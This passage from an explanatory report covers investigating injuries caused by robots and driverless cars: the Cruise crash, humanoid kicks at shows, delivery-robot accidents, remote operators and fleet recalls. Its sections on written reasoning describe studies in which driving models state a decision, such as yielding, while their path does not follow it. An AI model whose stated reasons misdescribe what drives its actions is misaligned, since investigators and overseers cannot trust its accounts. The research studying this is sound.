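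Probing tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Suppose a care robot does nothing when a woman falls. Investigators collect the network's internal activity from many scenes, some with a person lying on the floor, and train a small classifier to identify those scenes from the activity. If the classifier then detects a fallen person in the activity from the time of the accident, the information had reached the network. If it doesn't, the information may have been absent, or the classifier may have been too simple to find it.

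A network's internal state can also contain information that doesn't affect the robot's action. To check whether it does, investigators have to alter that part of the state and see whether the robot behaves differently. This requires access to the network itself, not just a log of its inputs and outputs.

### Whether the written reasons are true

Developers often present a robot's written reasons as an explanation of its behaviour, which seems to make reconstruction unnecessary. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), a paper partly from NVIDIA, says that such reasoning has made end-to-end driving easier to interpret. The paper's model reconsiders its planned manoeuvre in words before carrying it out, which improved the accuracy of its paths by up to 17.6%.

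But better driving does not make the text a model writes about its reasoning a faithful explanation. Foutter and colleagues had a person review 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo before and after its last stage of training. The later version often predicted the driver's path better even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

Manalu and colleagues tested the connection directly by keeping the images the same, changing the model's stated decision, and letting the model produce a new path from the altered text. Some edits reversed the decision, and others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

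On the first of two sets of scenes, changing the decision in the text moved the AutoVLA model's path by an average of only 1 to 20 centimetres more than paraphrasing the text did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 2.4 metres. Deleting the text had more effect than changing its meaning, so the model seems to need some text there but not to depend much on what it means. Another model, Alpamayo-1.5, responded more to the edits, but they still had at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

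The researchers also checked unedited outputs. Whenever the text described a move left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on the stated side | Distance between the median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 202 | 187 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) | 0.01 m |

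For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the car's direction no better than chance. The measure is crude for small moves, since a car on a road that bends right can move left within its lane and still end up to the right. AutoVLA's endpoints were 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of its moves were full turns, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the models. The crudeness of the measure does not explain cases in which the text mentioned one side of an obstacle and the car went round the other.

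AutoVLA's text matched its path 93% of the time, yet rewriting the text barely changed the path. Both probably follow from the same images and driving instructions. A log in which every stated reason fits the action may therefore look accurate but give an investigator little evidence of what produced the action.

Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models over 7,000 questions about which objects mattered in a scene. The models' scores were essentially uncorrelated with how accurately they predicted the car's real path (r = −0.1). The best model answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would give about 46%, and four did worse than guessing, although the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. In one scene they also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path stayed the same. Over hundreds of scenes, Manalu and colleagues found that the same model responded somewhat to edited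 text, so the single scene shows only that the text can be irrelevant.

### When the text does steer the robot

Trinh and colleagues found a much stronger connection in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and generates a short plan before each burst of movement. Given a correct instruction, such as to turn on the stove, it succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When the researchers swapped the object in the instruction, for example asking the robot to turn on a box of cream cheese, success at the original task fell to 11.5%.

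In the decisive test, the researchers left the wrong instruction in place but inserted the plan the model had generated from the correct one. Success rose to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved, so the plan must have influenced the movements. The researchers had predicted that the plan would recover nearly all the lost performance, but it recovered a little over half.

The tasks help to explain why this result differs from the driving experiments. All ten took place in the same scene, so the robot could tell which one to perform only from words, not from the camera. In other sets of tasks, where the scene showed more of what the robot should do, corrupting the plan lowered performance by only 3 to 6 percentage points. On a road, the images, the route and the car's speed determine most of what a driver should do. Written reasoning is probably most informative where it contains something the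 robot could not have got from its other inputs.

Anyone who can alter the text can therefore also alter the movement. In another test, Trinh and colleagues corrupted only the plan and left the instruction correct, and success fell by about 21 points. A recorder should therefore store the text that reached the part of the software that generates movements, because an earlier copy would not show later tampering.

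Timing can also weaken the connection between a robot's reasoning text and its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measured this connection by making a robot model act after only some of its reasoning steps and checking how far the action shifted. When the robot acted while it was still reasoning, to save time, its actions generally depended less on the text, probably because the text described a moment that had already passed.

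### Rare hazards and better-looking explanations

Injuries often happen in unusual situations, where the evidence is worst. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to edit 66 driving scenes, adding hazards such as a fire on the road, an oncoming car in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. They tested four models, including one they had trained to keep its reasoning consistent with its actions. The reasoning and the path both responded properly to the hazard in only 4.5% to 7.6% of cases. In one scene a model's text called for slowing down while its path sped up, and Alpamayo-1.5 generated text stating that it would yield but steered without braking.

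These percentages amount to about three to five scenes per model, so the specially trained model led by roughly two scenes. Another AI model judged the responses, and none of the tested models had been trained on artificial images. The experiment is better evidence that all four models did badly than that one was better than the others.

The special training had a clearer effect on ordinary scenes, where 61% of outputs were consistent from start to finish, compared with 43% for a version trained only on the accuracy of its path. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can produce perfectly consistent text and still compute its action without using that text. Once makers train for consistency, auditors will find fewer contradictions in the log, and the absence of contradictions becomes weaker evidence that the explanation is true.

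Asking a model what it would have done in other circumstances does not solve this problem. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), training driving models to reason about such alternatives made their choices more cautious and their explanations more varied, but did not help them identify the factors that mattered.

An investigator can still use a written reason as a lead. If the text mentions a cyclist, the next step is to remove the cyclist from the images, then edit the text, and see which change affects the path.

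### Whether the San Francisco taxi could have stopped

One counterfactual from the San Francisco accident needs no simulator. When the woman landed in its lane, the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres a second) and was 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) short of where it hit her. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from a speed v stops in a distance of

d = v² / 2a

Braking at 0.8 g (0.8 times the acceleration of gravity), the taxi needs 4.3 metres to stop. That leaves 2.2 metres, which it covers in 0.27 seconds. In that time the software would have to detect her and order the stop, and the brakes would have to take hold.

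| Deceleration | Stopping distance | Distance left over | Time available for delay | Speed at impact after a 0.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 g | 4.3 m | 2.2 m | 0.27 s | 12 mph |
| 0.7 g | 4.9 m | 1.6 m | 0.20 s | 13 mph |
| 0.6 g | 5.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.10 s | 14 mph |

With braking at 0.6 g, the margin shrinks to a tenth of a second. Below about 0.53 g, the taxi would have hit her even with no delay. The answer therefore depends heavily on the brakes, the tyres and the road surface, and an investigator should state the deceleration they assumed.

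Exponent's braking times imply a deceleration of about 0.7 g. Allowing for the delay in the brake system, Exponent calculated that the software had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed. Exponent inferred that the collision may not have been avoidable, while Koopman uses the same figure to argue that physics did not rule out stopping in time. Both conclusions are defensible because the calculation allows no time for the software to detect her. Exponent and Koopman differ on whether to hold a machine to that standard.

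The taxi requested braking about half a second after she landed and braked hard only after hitting her. Exponent noted that earlier braking might have made the impact less severe but did not calculate by how much. By the simple formula, braking at 0.7 g after a total delay of half a second would have reduced the taxi's speed at impact from 18.6 to about 13 mph and roughly halved its kinetic energy.

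Exponent also suggested that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Its figures make this hard to accept. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to request hard braking. Exponent puts a typical driver's response to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds, which would have been too slow for most people, but a computer should be able to react faster.

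### What would have prevented it, and why the system did it

The calculation shows what would have prevented the impact, but not why the taxi braked so late. Many other changes would also have prevented the impact, such as the woman waiting for the signal, the Nissan's driver braking, or the taxi approaching the crosswalk more slowly.

The taxi's records come closer to showing why it acted as it did, because its modules left readable results. From these, Exponent could tell that the software had overlooked the danger from the Nissan and then lost track of the woman. The published text does not explain why a tumbling person was so hard for the software to track.

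The cause of the failure affects how the software should be repaired. If the software failed because it had rarely encountered a person in that posture, a fallen cyclist might be in the same danger. If it failed because she was too close to the sensors, a small child standing near the bumper might be. Braking half a second earlier would have helped in San Francisco under either explanation, so knowing that doesn't help investigators decide between them.

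Exponent's finding that nothing had malfunctioned is typical of a functional insufficiency, a term Koopman takes from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers look for a fault by comparing what a system did with what its specification required. A learned policy may have no relevant requirement, because nobody wrote down how it should respond to a person rolling off the roof of another car. In that case, "no fault found" means little more than that the machine did what its training had prepared it to do.

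Investigators can still describe the insufficiency by the situations in which it causes harm. In its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise warned that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the taxi's path, the taxi might pull over when it should stay still. A regulator can test a repair against that description without knowing how the software works.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody can say why a learned policy acted as it did, perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

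1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires them to be able to predict its behaviour and to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine somebody has this control, either the maker who fixed its behaviour or the operator who uses it according to the manual.
3. A learning machine acts on patterns that neither of them wrote and that neither can fully predict.
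4. So for some of the harm it does, nobody had enough control.
5. Society will not give up such machines.

It follows that some people will suffer injuries for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Matthias was mainly thinking of machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. If a policy stays fixed between updates, the maker can at least test the exact version it sells. This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, because no test covers every kitchen or street.

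Human decisions are hard to explain too. A driver who hits a cyclist cannot report what happened in their brain, and may sincerely give a false reason. Courts still judge the driving, so responsibility does not require a complete explanation of the mechanism. In one respect robots are easier to examine, because investigators can run a preserved policy through the same second ten thousand times. The comparison is limited, though, because a robot cannot answer for its conduct as a driver can. People are also better at anticipating other people's mistakes than a robot's. Few would expect a driver to announce that they were slowing down and then accelerate.

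A better reply is that responsibility does not require anyone to predict the particular movement. Dog owners cannot predict every bite, but they know that dogs bite, and they decide whether to use a lead. A company that puts an opaque machine among the public can likewise answer for that decision. It chooses how strong the motors are, which tests to require, where the robot may operate and whether a person supervises it. Cruise's managers may have been unable to foresee how their software would track a tumbling pedestrian, but they could foresee collisions, and they had approved a taxi that moved again without waiting for anyone.

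Matthias could answer that being responsible for a decision to deploy a robot is different from being responsible for everything it then does. If a company tested carefully, limited the risks and still met a failure that no reasonable person would have expected, blaming it for the injury seems unfair. Some gap in blame remains, but it is much narrower than the argument suggests. The injured person can still be compensated, because the law can require someone to pay without finding them at fault. Responsibility may also be hard to assign simply because several companies were involved, for example if one supplied the general model, another trained it for a robot and a third sent the robot into a hospital.

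Testing can show how often a policy fails to brake for a person on the ground, even if nobody understands the policy's parameters, so a third reply is that testing may be enough. But testers have to think of the scene first, and rare failures require many tests. If a policy fails with probability p in a certain kind of scene, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p tests without a failure. That is 3,000 tests for a rate of one in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million.

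Investigators know the scene after an injury, so they can vary the person's distance, posture and clothing, the light and the floor, and map the conditions in which the preserved policy fails. Suppose a care robot drove into a man who was kneeling to tie his shoe. In simulation, it hits the person in 400 of 1,000 variations of the scene, and in nearly all of those 400 the person's head is below table height. Investigators would need to check the simulation against real trials, and the man still wouldn't know how the network had represented him. But he would know that the accident wasn't a freak event, and the maker would have a failure it could reproduce and try to fix.

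## Human intervention at the scene

Investigators can re-run a preserved policy for months after an injury. People at the scene have seconds, and they may have to act without knowing why the robot moved. Somebody is often watching or holding a remote control, but that person is really in control only if four conditions hold:

- Authority: they may stop or move the robot, and they know that they may.
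- Information: they can tell what the robot is doing and whether anyone is in danger.
- Time: they can understand the situation and act before the harm happens.
- A working means: they have a button, lever or radio link that still works during an accident and has the effect they want.

Bystanders often lack the authority to intervene, or believe they lack it. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a retired professor who was protesting against the delivery robots in her neighbourhood. Her case did not involve a rescue, but a passer-by who remembers the headline may still hesitate before tipping a robot off someone's leg. Most legal systems excuse reasonable damage done to save a person from injury, but few people know this, so printing it on the robot would help.

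The worker killed by a driverless forklift in Washington State had the authority to intervene and an emergency stop, but he may not have known that the forklift would start moving again as soon as he cleared its path. In the San Francisco accident, the Cruise taxi moved again before the company's remote staff had time to act.

In September 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reported that a humanoid from the Chinese Academy of Sciences had kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test. Factories reduce the risk from a dropped control with a switch that a worker must hold half-pressed while close to a moving arm. The arm stops if the worker lets go or clenches the switch in fright. A humanoid's controller could work the same way if the robot can stop without falling over.

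### The kick in Urumqi

In June 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot kicking a small boy in the stomach. Reports agree that a Unitree G1 was giving a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China, when its foot hit the boy during a spinning kick. Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) reports that he doubled over in pain but was not seriously injured. The magazine China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), says the park was in Urumqi and had put up no solid barrier, although many children were watching from close by.

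Accounts differ on who was in control. A widely shared post said the robot had gone "rogue". The boy's parents said that staff were steering it and offered no help afterwards, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). In *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, an Asia Business Daily article citing the Yonhap news agency, Lim (2026) describes such shows as sequences of programmed moves and says the boy leaned in during the kick. The parents' and Lim's accounts are compatible, because an operator can start a stored routine by pressing a button. None of these reports cites data from the robot.

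The figures for the force of the kick are unreliable. Prada quotes a joint torque of over 100 newton-metres, while Lim gives a kicking force of about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. Torque and force are different quantities, and 100 newtons is only what 10 kilograms weighs at rest. The average force of an impact depends on the moving mass m, its speed v and the time t it takes to stop:

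F = mv / t

A doctor cannot tell how hard the robot hit the boy from its torque alone, because the force of the impact also depends on the leg's mass, its speed and how quickly it stops. As an illustration, a 2-kilogram foot and shin moving at 4 metres a second and stopping in 0.02 seconds would exert an average force of 400 newtons.

An operator standing nearby would have had authority and could have seen the children. Once the kick began, the operator probably had well under a second to react, and cutting the power would have left a robot weighing about 32 kilograms on one leg beside a crowd. The time to intervene was before the kick, by keeping the children back. A manager at another Chinese amusement park told the magazine that its staff clear the crowd before any large movement and post a safety guard as well as an operator. He added that such precautions are voluntary and that operators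 do not know what would count as compliance. The magazine found that even triggering an emergency stop quickly often depends on staff experience.

Similar accidents have happened at other shows. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator. That show also had no barrier. Lim reports that a G1's swinging arm injured a child during a dance in Shanxi in March.

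### The delivery robot in Arizona

A lawsuit reported in July 2026 concerns an accident at Arizona State University in the autumn of 2023. In KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a 73-year-old parking attendant says that a Starship Technologies robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down. According to the campus police report, the robot drove away moments later and then reversed a second time. KYMA does not mention a second impact, but the headline of Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, describes the robot as "repeatedly striking" the woman.

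The responding officer recorded a cut on her arm. According to the lawsuit, doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture. Weiss (2026), in *Delivery robot disaster*, quotes the lawsuit's claim of "severe and permanent injuries". The two descriptions could both be accurate, since an officer can't see a spinal fracture.

The second reversal matters even if the robot hit her only once, because a robot that has just knocked someone down should not be driving in any direction near her. A lawyer told KYMA that Arizona requires a human to monitor such robots remotely. Investigators would therefore want to know whether the software or a person ordered each movement, and whether anyone knew about the fall before the robot reversed again. Starship gave police the robot's video, but it would not necessarily show who or what ordered the movements.

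### Why stopping can be dangerous

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping:

| Stop category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to the motors at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
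| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and hold it there | On | No |

A robot without power can still fall on, squeeze or trap someone. The rule that an emergency stop must end with the power off therefore suits a robot less well than a saw, which is harmless when its motor is off.

A legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. If it loses power and topples stiffly, like a felled tree, the speed of its head when it reaches the ground is roughly

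v = √(3gh)

where g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the robot's height. For a G1, about 1.3 metres tall, that is around 6 metres a second, or 14 mph. A category 1 stop is better because the robot can crouch before the power goes off, but it needs a second or two and working balance. Falls happen with the power on too. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) describes a larger model, the H2-X, losing part of a leg after a failed side flip in October. Spectators should therefore stand beyond the distance at which the robot could fall on them, and not merely beyond its kick.

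If an exoskeleton's joints lock when it loses power, the stiff frame can hinder a paramedic, as it did in the staged accident in Bristol. If the joints go slack instead, the wearer may drop a load. A factory arm's brakes usually clamp when the power fails, so an arm that has pinned a worker against a table keeps pinning him. A car that stops with a wheel on someone's leg also keeps the leg pinned.

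ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial arms, requires an emergency stop of category 0 or 1 and a way for people to move the joints without drive power in an emergency. That usually means releasing the brakes by hand, which is dangerous if the arm is raised because it can fall on the person underneath. The standard distinguishes the emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safety sensor can trigger. A protective stop may leave the power on if a separate safety function checks that the arm stays still.

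ISO 3691-4 covers driverless forklifts and similar vehicles. It requires emergency-stop controls and a means of detecting people in the vehicle's path. It is written for workplaces, where an employer can train everyone who might need to use the emergency stop. Legged robots fit neither standard well. In 2025, work began on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. Because it is for industry, it would still not cover a robot in an amusement park full of children.

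### From contact to rescue

The cases so far suggest a sequence that most robots could follow after hitting someone:

1. Detect the contact. The software should combine weak signals, such as a jump in motor current, a slipping wheel or a scream, and treat an unexplained contact as a person until someone has ruled that out.
2. Hold still. The robot should stop pushing or squeezing as well as stop travelling. A legged robot should lower itself, away from the person if it can.
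3. Alert a person. The robot should connect remote staff, who call the emergency services, and announce aloud that it has stopped and how to reach help.
4. Let people at the scene free the victim. A marked handle could release a gripper or a wheel brake, and a label could show where to lift.
5. Move again only when a human confirms that it is safe. Someone who can see the whole of the injured person should give the confirmation, because a robot's cameras may not see underneath it.
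6. Preserve the record. The event recorder should lock its data from before the contact and keep recording during the rescue.

False alarms should be manageable because a remote worker's first check can be short. Delivery robots bump into kerbs and shopping trolleys, and they would block pavements if they stopped for long each time. If 1,000 robots each have two unexplained bumps a day and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks take about 11 hours of staff time a day, which one or two extra workers per shift could manage. A company with far more false alarms has a sensor problem, which it should fix before it lets its robots drive away from people they may have hit.

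The help rescuers need also depends on the machine. Two adults can lift a G1 off someone, so it should go slack on command once it is lying down. A driverless taxi is too heavy to lift by hand, so its maker has to tell fire crews in advance where to place their lifting equipment and how to make sure the car will not drive off.

### When staying put is the greater danger

A robot that has stopped on a railway crossing or beside a fire may have to move before anyone can confirm that the way is clear. Moving is the better choice if

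q × S > p × D

Here p is the chance that someone is still under or caught on the robot, D is the harm the robot would do to them by moving, q is the chance that something else causes harm while the robot waits, and S is the size of that harm.

Suppose a car has just hit a pedestrian in a city street, the chance that she is underneath is 20%, and the chance of another vehicle crashing into the scene during the next ten seconds is 0.5%. Waiting is then better unless the second crash would be more than 40 times as harmful as dragging her. Waiting also gives a remote worker time to check the cameras, which may show her legs and confirm where she is. If a train is approaching, the chance of a collision is close to 1, and the car should move if it can. These numbers are invented and no robot could measure them exactly, but the comparison shows why a car should not clear the lane by default after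 hitting a person, even though that is a sensible default after a flat tyre.

If the robot is crushing someone, staying still is certain to harm them. A robot arm could back away by retracing its path. Even then, a person within reach of the controls should give the order, because the victim's sleeve or hand may be caught in the gripper.

A crash in Tallinn, Estonia, trapped no one but led to a dispute over the robot's movements afterward. On October 26, 2026, a Starship robot delivering for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. The headline of *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the number of injured at nine, while the city's transport company said up to nine. The transport company also alleged that the robot left before the police came, according to The Machine Record's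 *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship replied that, according to its data, the robot went to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

If Starship is right, taking the robot off the crossing was probably sensible, since the injured people were inside the bus and another vehicle could have hit the robot. Leaving before the police arrived would be harder to defend. A robot can preserve most of the evidence by recording its exact position and images of its surroundings before it moves. It can then wait nearby until an officer releases it.

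### What remote staff can do

Remote staff intervene in two ways. In remote assistance, they answer a question from the software or suggest a path, but the robot's software still controls the movement and can brake for an obstacle. In remote driving, they control the steering and acceleration themselves. Remote driving is useful when the software can't interpret a situation, but it depends much more on the quality of the video and the radio link.

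Delay limits what remote operators can do. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to understand it and press stop, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return, the total delay is 1.9 seconds. In that time, a delivery robot at a brisk walking pace travels about 3 metres, a taxi at 20 mph travels about 17 metres, and a humanoid finishes a kick. Remote operators can therefore seldom prevent the first blow, and are mostly useful for preventing a second one and getting help.

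Remote assistants also have to be free when a taxi needs help. In 2023 Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 taxis and that its taxis were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. If one worker looks after 20 taxis and each needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need help at once about 12% of the time. If ten workers share 200 such taxis, requests will outnumber workers only about 4% of the time.

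A citywide problem can make many robots request human help at once. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo vehicles. If each had needed two minutes from one of 100 workers, the last would have waited about half an hour. Requests involving an injury have to go to the front of that queue, so the robot's software must recognise a likely injury and label the request accordingly.

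Remote operators also make mistakes. Walford writes that after a Tesla stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, a remote operator drove it up a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla had reported two earlier collisions during remote interventions, in July 2025 and January 2026. Remote assistance can also go wrong. According to the NTSB, Waymo's software prompted a remote worker in January 2026 to say whether a school bus stopped in Austin had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus.

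Nobody knows how many interventions went well, so these errors do not show that remote staff make robots more dangerous, but they are a reason to limit what an operator can order. After a possible injury, software could block all movement until the operator has looked at every camera feed, then restrict remote driving to walking pace. A robot should also reject a command that would drive it into an obstacle its sensors detect, unless a rescuer at the scene asks for the override.

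### Duties towards emergency services

California has the most detailed rules on how driverless vehicles must respond to rescuers. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly calls the DMV's latest changes the most significant since the department first allowed driverless testing in 2018. They include these duties:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.
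- Local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless vehicles. Companies must direct vehicles already there to leave within two minutes, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains.
- Rescuers must have access to a manual override, and companies must update their plans for working with rescuers every year.
- Those plans must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road, and companies must support training for responders, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).
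- Remote staff must meet training requirements, and the rules also set licensing qualifications.

Since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to send a company a notice when its vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. From 2028, a separate law, SB 1246, will let local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 if its vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, gives the same limit.

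Most of these duties address vehicles that get in the way, the most frequent complaint from cities and fire departments. Walford reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to resolve persistent interference with first responders. A trapped person needs something different. Thirty seconds is quick enough for a fire crew that wants a taxi kept still, but the whole San Francisco accident, from first contact to final stop, lasted under nine seconds. An order to clear an area within two minutes would be dangerous if someone were under the vehicle, so the software should check for a recent collision before moving it. California's rules also cover only road vehicles, so a paramedic who finds a humanoid robot lying across a patient in a flat has no equivalent number to call.

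### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Winfield and colleagues quote her explanation that this results from a mismatch between control and responsibility. The nearest person is easy to blame because everyone can see what they did, whereas a design decision made three years earlier is hard to connect to a particular person.

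The best-known example with a robot is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An Uber test car hit her while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, and Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for a second after it identified a danger. The driver was at fault, but the job required watching for hours for rare failures, which people are known to do badly.

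A case from Xiangyang, in central China, is harder to classify. In November 2025 a humanoid robot at the city's science museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. A museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The contractor that runs the museum employed the operator and deferred to the museum's account of the cause. The girl's mother said there had been no barrier, warning line or attendant. She also said the family had repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, and had received none of them.

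The museum's explanation that the operator misjudged the distance may be true. By the four conditions, he had far more control than Cruise's remote staff, since he could see the children and apparently chose when to start the routine, so some blame seems fair. But the explanation leaves out why the robot would perform a spinning kick with a child in range, who decided to rehearse in front of a kindergarten group, and how anyone had taught him the safe distance. The family and the companies settled in August 2026, and the museum was still putting on robot shows, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026).

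Elish's idea could excuse anyone who works with a machine unless each condition is applied separately. An operator who ignored a child standing in front of the robot deserves blame if they had authority, information, time and a working control, but not if they had only a quarter of a second or their button did nothing. A job description isn't enough to judge whether an operator had authority. Remote staff may be formally free to keep a taxi still, but they have a reason not to if their company scores them on how fast they clear blocked streets.

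Designers can avoid putting people in this position by not giving them tasks they cannot perform. A humanoid could be designed to start a kick only when its sensors or a closed gate show that the area is empty, so that a child's safety no longer depends on one worker's estimate of distance. Where a person must stay in charge, the company should test whether typical staff can notice a staged emergency and stop the robot in time, on an ordinary shift and with the usual number of robots to watch. If most of them fail, the job is badly designed. The recorder should also store what the operator's screen showed, when each alert appeared and which commands were available. Without this record, investigators cannot tell whether an operator who pressed the wrong button had the right one on the screen.

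## Stopping, correcting and returning a whole fleet

Thousands of robots can run identical software. If one version fails to recognise a person kneeling on the floor, every robot with that version is likely to fail in the same way. By contrast, when a human driver hits a cyclist, other drivers are no more dangerous than before. On US recall forms, the maker estimates what share of the recalled products have the defect. Waymo and Avride each put it at 100% in the software recalls discussed in this section.

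In October 2025, after a driverless Waymo taxi in Georgia had driven past a stopped school bus, NHTSA inferred from that one incident that similar ones had very likely happened already, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Some injuries result from a fault in only one machine, such as a worn brake. A useful test is whether another robot with the same software, in the same place, would have done the same thing. The company can sometimes find out within hours by replaying the recording. Until then, it has to decide whether to stop the fleet without knowing the cause.

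### Whether to halt while the cause is unknown

Halting the fleet is worth its cost if

p × n × H > C

Here p is the chance that the robots share a dangerous flaw, n is the expected number of injuries during the period if they do, H is the harm of each injury, and C is the cost of the halt.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots that make 140,000 trips a week. A few days after an update, one of them breaks a pedestrian's hip. The engineers estimate a 30% chance that the robots share a flaw, which would cause about two such injuries a week. Each injury does $1 million of harm, counting medical care, lost earnings and pain. Halting the fleet for a week costs $480,000, including lost business and the added danger from replacement vans.

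| Choice for the next week | Expected harm from the robots | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Halt every robot | $0 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Use only quiet pavements, if this prevents 80% of the injuries | $120,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |

With these invented numbers, halting the fleet is better than carrying on if the chance of a shared flaw is above 24%. The restriction costs less than a full halt, and would be the better choice even if it prevented only a little over 40% of the injuries. But the company can't know how many injuries the restriction would prevent without some idea of the cause. If the robots are reversing into people because of a rear-sensor fault, a pedestrian on a quiet pavement may be no safer than one on a busy pavement.

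The company should recalculate the expected harm as it learns more. If the engineers find a stone jammed in the robot's wheel, p might fall to 5% and the expected harm to $100,000 a week, and the other robots can go back to work. If a replay shows the new software ignoring people with walking frames, p is close to 100% and the expected harm is about $2 million a week.

The calculation also counts a dollar of the company's revenue the same as a dollar of a stranger's injury. Passers-by gain little from the deliveries and never agreed to the risk, so a regulator could reasonably demand a halt at well below 24%. With care robots and medical exoskeletons, however, stopping may itself cause harm. Someone may need a robot to get out of bed, for example, so the company has to arrange human help before it switches the robots off.

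### From a restriction to withdrawal

The mildest measure is to restrict where or when the robots operate, which can protect people before a repair exists if the company can describe the dangerous conditions. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as the car possibly slowing for floodwater on faster roads but not stopping. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The recall record, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and lists the permanent remedy as still under development.

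Rolling back means reinstalling an earlier version of the software. It works best when the trouble began with a particular update and the company has kept the earlier version. It also undoes the update's improvements, so it can bring back an older hazard.

In a software recall, the company formally declares a safety defect and corrects every affected vehicle, and the vehicles don't have to return to a workshop. Sometimes the company finishes the main correction before it decides on a recall, as with Avride's lane changes and Waymo's school-bus problem, both described below. Even then, the declaration puts the defect and the remedy on public record and gives NHTSA something specific to check.

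A regulator can stop a company's service without its consent by suspending its permit, as California did with Cruise. Withdrawal permanently removes the robots from use and from the market, which makes sense if nobody can make them acceptably safe for their purpose.

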